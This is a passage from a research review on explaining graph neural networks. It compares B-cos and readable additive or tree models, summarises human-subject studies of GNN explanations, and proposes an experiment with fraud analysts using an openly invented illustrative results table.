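where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input and $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $w$. The unit responds strongly only when the input points in nearly the same direction as $w$ or the opposite one. Its output equals a weighted sum of the input numbers, with weights that depend on the input. If nodes also add up their messages, the whole network has this property.

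On three tasks where the correct explanations were known, B-cos networks found the right nodes more reliably than GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients or GSAT. Each explanation took about 0.001 seconds, compared with about 0.3 seconds for GNNExplainer. The effect of using B-cos networks on predictive performance varied. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

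| Task | Ordinary GNN | B-cos GNN | GSAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PATTERN (nodes in artificial graphs) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| NCI1 (activity against lung cancer) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MolHIV (activity against HIV) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The ordinary network scored about 0.90 on digits elsewhere in the same paper, so the advantage on digits may be smaller. On the real molecules, a chemist would get exact contributions but lose six to eight points.

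Groß and colleagues describe these explanations as faithful by construction, but a feature's contribution doesn't show how the output would change without that feature. Suppose a unit's input is (3, 4) and its learned direction is (1, 0). The input has length 5 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The formula assigns all of this to the first number. But if the second number were 0, the output would be 3, so the second number reduced the output by 1.2 even though its contribution is zero. This effect shrinks as the input lines up with the learned direction, and training encourages that alignment.

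The method also assigns contributions to nodes and their features, not to edges. An analyst could see how much a neighbour's fraud reports added to an account's score, but not which payment carried that information. It only works when nodes add up their messages, so it doesn't cover networks that use averages or attention.

### Models that a person can read from start to finish

Additive networks and decision trees come closest to what Rudin recommended. In 2024, Maya Bechler-Speicher and colleagues introduced a graph neural additive network, which learns a separate curve for each feature. A developer can see from the curve for an account's age how age affects the model's output in general, which no explanation of a single case can show. GraphChef, which Peter Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a GNN into a decision tree whose branches show the conditions behind each answer.

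These models are readable only while they stay simple. A tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than a neural network. If fraud depends on two features together, an additive model needs an extra term for the pair. AMIGA, the additive model for molecules described earlier, includes such terms but was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary GNN.

A readable model is a good choice if the bank already knows which patterns matter. The bank can count how many rings of three each account belongs to, add that number to the account's other features, and train a small decision tree. The analyst can then check the count herself. If the bank wants to find new kinds of fraud ring, it can't list the patterns in advance, so a GNN may be worth the extra difficulty. The GNN's developers should then run EST on the explanations and check how much of the graph they mark, since a network can pass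 the test by marking the whole graph.

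## Do people understand and benefit from explanations of graph neural networks?

People tend to prefer written explanations of GNNs to diagrams of subgraphs, but it is unclear whether either helps them oversee a GNN. Most studies with human participants measured which explanations people preferred or how much they trusted them. Two studies measured people's decisions, and only one found an improvement. None of the studies involved fraud or security analysts, and none showed that people caught more of a GNN's errors.

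Few studies address this question. Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024), in *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, counted only two papers on making explanations of graph neural networks (GNNs) understandable to people. One of them, on recommendations, did not use a GNN explanation method.

### Preferences and ratings

The largest study tested GnnXemplar, which picks representative nodes and has a language model write a rule for each of them and the nodes like it. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, asked 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering to choose between a written rule and a drawing of a subgraph in five comparisons each. They chose the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, even though the researchers had left node features out of the text to make the comparison fair. In one of the five comparisons, the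 drawing was deliberately small and simple, and 36 people chose the text while 24 chose the drawing, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) used a language model to turn GNNExplainer's output into a story. They asked 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to rate the results from 1 to 5. Understandability averaged 3.3 for GNNExplainer's subgraph and feature scores, and 4.3 for the story. Participants' reported trust in the prediction averaged 3.3 with GNNExplainer's output alone, and 4.2 when they saw it together with the story. The survey did not test whether that trust was justified.

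Ratings of a third method, GSPELL, were mixed. GSPELL converts a GNN's embeddings into a form that a language model can process, then prompts the model to identify which neighbouring nodes support the prediction. In Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues' *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), the expert raters were the authors themselves. One rated explanations for a graph of research papers, and four rated explanations for a graph of Amazon products. GSPELL's average trustworthiness rating was higher than GNNExplainer's for the papers (3.1 against 2.7) but lower for the products (3.05 against 3.30). The authors hid which method had produced each explanation, but the rater for the research papers could probably tell, because GNNExplainer's subgraphs for that graph had about 18 nodes on average and GSPELL's about two.

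Some studies measure whether explanations seem plausible to people rather than whether they faithfully describe how the network made its prediction. In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), participants saw film reviews as graphs of words and picked the best explanation of why each review was positive or negative. The instructions defined a good explanation partly as the rational cause of the review's sentiment, so if a network had relied on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation would have looked bad to participants.

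### Why text can be easier to use than a diagram

Comparing different drawings of the same pattern is a problem, and Habibi and colleagues point out that following many nodes and connections is also tiring and takes spatial awareness. Armgaan and colleagues add that a large receptive field can be too much for a person to take in. A written rule states the pattern in words and can include details that a drawing may have no room for, such as the size of the payments.

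Not everyone prefers text, however. *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) studied a GNN that matches people to jobs. Ten job seekers, ten recruiters and ten company representatives could look at its explanations as text, a bar chart and a graph. The job seekers and recruiters strongly preferred the text, and three participants never looked at the visual explanations. The company representatives were divided about the graph, but most could imagine using it more once they were used to it. Few people used the bar chart, because it scored items separately, while many explanations depended on connections between them.

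Differences in importance weights were also harder to see in the text than in the graph. Each participant saw one set of explanations with the GNN's real importance weights and another with random weights. The random weights made lines in the graph thicker or thinner, whereas in the text they might only change "very important" to "somewhat important", which participants often missed. A bank that gives its analysts written explanations may therefore need to state the weights very clearly.

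### Stories with reasons the network did not use

When a language model turns an explanation of a prediction into a story, it can add reasons that the explanation didn't contain. In one of Cedro and Martens's examples, a GNN used a basketball player's statistics and his Twitter connections to other players to predict that he earned more than the median salary. GNNExplainer supplied only scores and connections, with high scores for his position (small forward) and the number of games he had played. The language model added that small forwards have versatile roles and often earn more, and that playing many games signals competence.

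The story also played down how odd it was that the connection with the heaviest weight was to a player with a low salary, when the GNN had predicted a high one. It presented this connection as a sign of a strong social relation, then turned to connections with well-paid players. Someone checking the GNN for faults might have wanted to start with the connection to the low-paid player.

Cedro and Martens consider such stories better than plain descriptions, which list the important features and connections without linking them by cause and effect, but they did not ask participants to compare the two. Plain descriptions may be better for an overseer because they leave less room for invention.

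Baghershahi and colleagues explain why a language model can't give a faithful explanation if it sees only the graph and the GNN's prediction. Two networks could make the same predictions for different reasons, and the language model would write the same text about both. GSPELL is meant to avoid this by giving the language model the GNN's embeddings. Even so, they warn that its explanations may not reflect the true causes of a prediction and that people could trust them too much.

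This worry remains even when an explanation has a good fidelity score. On the graph of research papers, the nodes that GSPELL selected were enough to reproduce the GNN's prediction in 86.5% of cases. A language model without the embeddings, and so without any information about the GNN's internal workings, reached 94.5%, although it selected about three nodes per explanation instead of GSPELL's two.

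GnnXemplar has a partial safeguard. Its language model writes each rule as a short program, which the method runs on sample nodes. Where the program's output differs from the GNN's prediction, the method sends the mistakes back to the language model, which revises the rule. Across eight datasets, the final rules matched 78% to 93% of the GNN's predictions.

One of these rules exposed a fault in a GNN that predicted which users of a question-and-answer site would stay active. In the data, inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but according to the rule, inactive users had inactive neighbours. Armgaan and colleagues found that the GNN was labelling the active neighbours inactive too. About a third of the users it labelled inactive were active. An explanation based on common sense could easily have hidden this mistake.

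Developers hope for this kind of discovery, but the researchers made it themselves and didn't test whether participants could do the same. A rule can also agree with the GNN's predictions without being the reason for them, as Baghershahi and colleagues' argument implies.

### Can people predict what the network will do?

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its output in a new case. Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) is the study that comes closest to testing this. Ten people with experience searching Google Scholar looked at a GNN that sorted research papers by topic. They saw the original graph, an explanation subgraph, and two versions of that subgraph with parts removed, each beside a chart of the GNN's output for it.

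Participants rated how well the explanation subgraph reproduced the original prediction. Liu and colleagues call this "simulatability", meaning how easily someone can work through the model's reasoning. But participants could answer by comparing two charts and did not have to predict an output.

The study does suggest that people respond sensibly to evidence about an explanation. They were more willing to accept a subgraph if it gave nearly the same output as the full graph. Among those subgraphs, they preferred ones where removing a part changed the output a lot. Fidelity scores measure roughly these two properties, so showing the results of such tests beside an explanation might help people judge it.

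Other papers draw conclusions about usefulness without involving people. *GraphLIME* (2020) tested whether explanations help users decide which predictions to trust, but the users were simulated. The researchers assumed that these users would recognise untrustworthy features and reject predictions that depended on them, but real analysts might do neither. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* compared a GNN's explanations with 464 from a database experts had compiled. This comparison shows whether the explanations resemble accepted ones, but a doctor might still not find them useful.

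### Do people make better decisions?

The best result so far comes from drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. In *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) built a tool called DrugExplorer and tested its explanations with 12 medical professionals. A GNN had predicted 16 treatments, each pairing a drug with a disease, and 12 of the predictions were right. The participants judged four predictions with only a confidence score and four with each of three displays. The first display showed important nodes near the drug and the disease, the second showed a subgraph, and the third showed paths from the drug to the disease. For example, a path might show that a drug acts on a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. All three displays used the same explanation method, so only the presentation differed.

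| What participants saw | Correct judgements | Confidence (1 to 5) | Seconds per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence score only | 54.2% | 2.4 | 18 |
| Important nodes | 54.2% | 2.7 | 92–93 |
| Subgraph | 66.7% | 3.2 | 92–93 |
| Paths | 79.2% | 3.5 | 58 |

Only the paths led to significantly better judgements than the confidence score alone. This makes sense because participants said they mainly assessed a prediction by looking for connections between the drug and the disease. They could also compare a path with what they knew about biology. Several saw a direct link through a single protein as strong evidence, while one participant described a link through a shared part of the body as "more like a correlation".

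However, the accuracy figures do not separate errors caught from correct predictions rejected. Someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 75% of the time, so the paths may have raised accuracy mainly by persuading people to accept more predictions. Each display produced 48 judgements, about 12 of them on wrong predictions. For example, with only the confidence score, participants might have accepted 18 of the 36 correct predictions and caught 8 of the 12 errors, making 26 correct judgements (54.2%). With paths, they might have accepted 34 correct predictions and caught only 4 errors, making 38 correct judgements (79.2%). Their accuracy would then have risen much higher even though they caught half as many errors. It is equally possible that they caught more errors with paths.

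*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (2024), about a GNN called TxGNN, reports that explanations raised accuracy by 46% and confidence by 49%. This is probably the same experiment as the one in the table above rather than independent support. Both had 12 participants with an average age of 34.3 and 16 predictions, 12 of them right. Going from the confidence score to paths in the table also gives the same relative gains.

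The interviews with DrugExplorer's participants are another reason to be careful with preference studies. Three people changed their opinion of the displays after using them. One had called the subgraph "so much better than others" during the tutorial, but later said the paths gave the same information more directly. Some participants were also confused by the thick lines, which meant importance to the GNN but could equally suggest a strong biological relation.

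In the job-matching study, real explanations did not lead to better decisions than random ones. Each participant chose from a list of five recommendations twice, once with the real weights as the explanation and once with random weights. On a scale from 0 to 3, their choices scored 1.03 on average with the real explanations and 1.33 with the random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was weak because the list was the same both times, and only seven of the 30 participants changed their choice. The study also had no condition without explanations, so it did not test whether having one helped.

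The study's participants rated the transparency of the real explanations at 7.4 out of 10 and that of the random ones at 7.1. Some read their own reasons into the explanation, describing a candidate's work experience as the model's main argument even when the random weights made it less important than average. Since random explanations scored almost as high as real ones, high transparency ratings in other studies are weak evidence that people understood the network.

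The table sorts the main studies by what they measured.

| Study | Participants | Preferences or ratings | Predicting the GNN's output | Decisions | Errors caught, counted separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 people with search experience | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 medical professionals | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Schellingerhout and colleagues | 30 job seekers, recruiters and company representatives | Yes | No | Yes | No |
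| Cedro and Martens | 20 machine-learning specialists | Yes | No | No | No |
| Armgaan and colleagues | 60 people with a technical background | Yes | No | No | No |
| Baghershahi and colleagues | The authors | Yes | No | No | No |

The closest evidence for fraud analysts is still the online retailer's experiment described earlier. The model in that experiment was not a GNN, and explanations brought no clear benefit.

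### The missing experiment

To test whether explanations of a GNN help people catch its errors, researchers could give reviewers outputs that include known errors and compare how well they do with no explanation, a faithful explanation, and a plausible but false one. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a similar experiment in which people estimated ages from photographs with a model's help. Some saw explanations of an accurate model, some of an inaccurate one, and some random explanations. The model's predictions made people more accurate, but none of the explanations significantly changed their accuracy or trust.

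For a GNN, 48 fraud analysts could each review 120 flagged accounts, 30 of them innocent. Each analyst would see 40 accounts in each of the three conditions, ten of them innocent, and across analysts every account would appear equally often in each condition. At 90 seconds per account, each analyst would need three hours, preferably over two sessions. The analysts would always see the account's data and the GNN's score. The researchers should tell them that a quarter of the flags are wrong and pay them for correct decisions, since Hullman and colleagues found that many experiments lacked such information and incentives.

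The hard part is knowing which explanation is faithful. The researchers could plant a shortcut in the training data, such as by making most of the fraudulent accounts pay one shop. They would then delete payments to check that the flag depends on those in the faithful explanation and not on those in the false one. A graph isomorphism network would suit this test because deleting an edge has the same effect as setting its message to zero.

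The shortcut should cause some correct flags as well as some wrong ones. Otherwise, analysts could catch those errors by rejecting every flag whose explanation mentions the shop. The false explanations should mark the same number of payments as the faithful ones, and a separate group of analysts should confirm that the false ones look at least as convincing. Such explanations are a realistic risk, since Azzolin and colleagues showed that developers can train self-explaining GNNs to produce them.

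With 48 analysts, each condition would yield 480 judgements of innocent accounts and 1,440 of fraudulent ones. The results in this table are invented, but they show why the researchers should count the two kinds of override separately. The last column gives the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory.

| | Wrong flags overridden (of 480) | Correct flags overridden (of 1,440) | Overall accuracy | $d'$ |
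| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 240 | 288 | 72.5% | 0.84 |
| Faithful explanation | 312 | 288 | 76.3% | 1.23 |
| Plausible but false explanation | 168 | 144 | 76.3% | 0.90 |

Both kinds of explanation raise accuracy by the same amount, but analysts catch 312 errors with the faithful explanations and only 168 with the false ones, which is fewer than with no explanation. The false explanations raise accuracy only because they lead analysts to accept more flags, most of which are right. If the real results were the same for faithful and false explanations, that would suggest the analysts were responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

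If the judgements were independent, an experiment of this size would have about an 88% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to 60%. Judgements by the same analyst are not fully independent, so a pilot study should check whether 48 analysts are enough. DrugExplorer's experiment, with about 12 judgements of wrong predictions per display, was far too small to detect such a change.

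The researchers could also test understanding directly by having the analysts predict, after each condition, whether the GNN had flagged each of ten new accounts, without seeing its output. *LLM4Trust* (2026) describes a related precaution in a study of language models, where the researchers hid the model's final answer so that volunteers would read its reasoning carefully. If faithful explanations helped analysts predict the GNN's output but not catch its errors, the analysts would have understood the model without knowing how to use that knowledge.

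The share of wrong outputs would probably affect the results. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), which tested explanations of an image classifier, people's trust dropped sharply when the error rate rose from 3% to 30%, but was about the same at 60% as at 30%. In fraud detection, it is not unusual for a quarter of flags to be wrong, but a hospital might use a system that is wrong only 3% of the time. At that rate, researchers would need 16,000 judgements per condition to collect 480 judgements of wrong outputs.

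An experiment on flagged accounts also wouldn't show whether explanations help analysts find the frauds that a GNN misses. There may be no payment to mark as the reason for a miss. Analysts might need something else, such as a description of the fraud patterns that the GNN can't detect, and researchers would have to test that separately.
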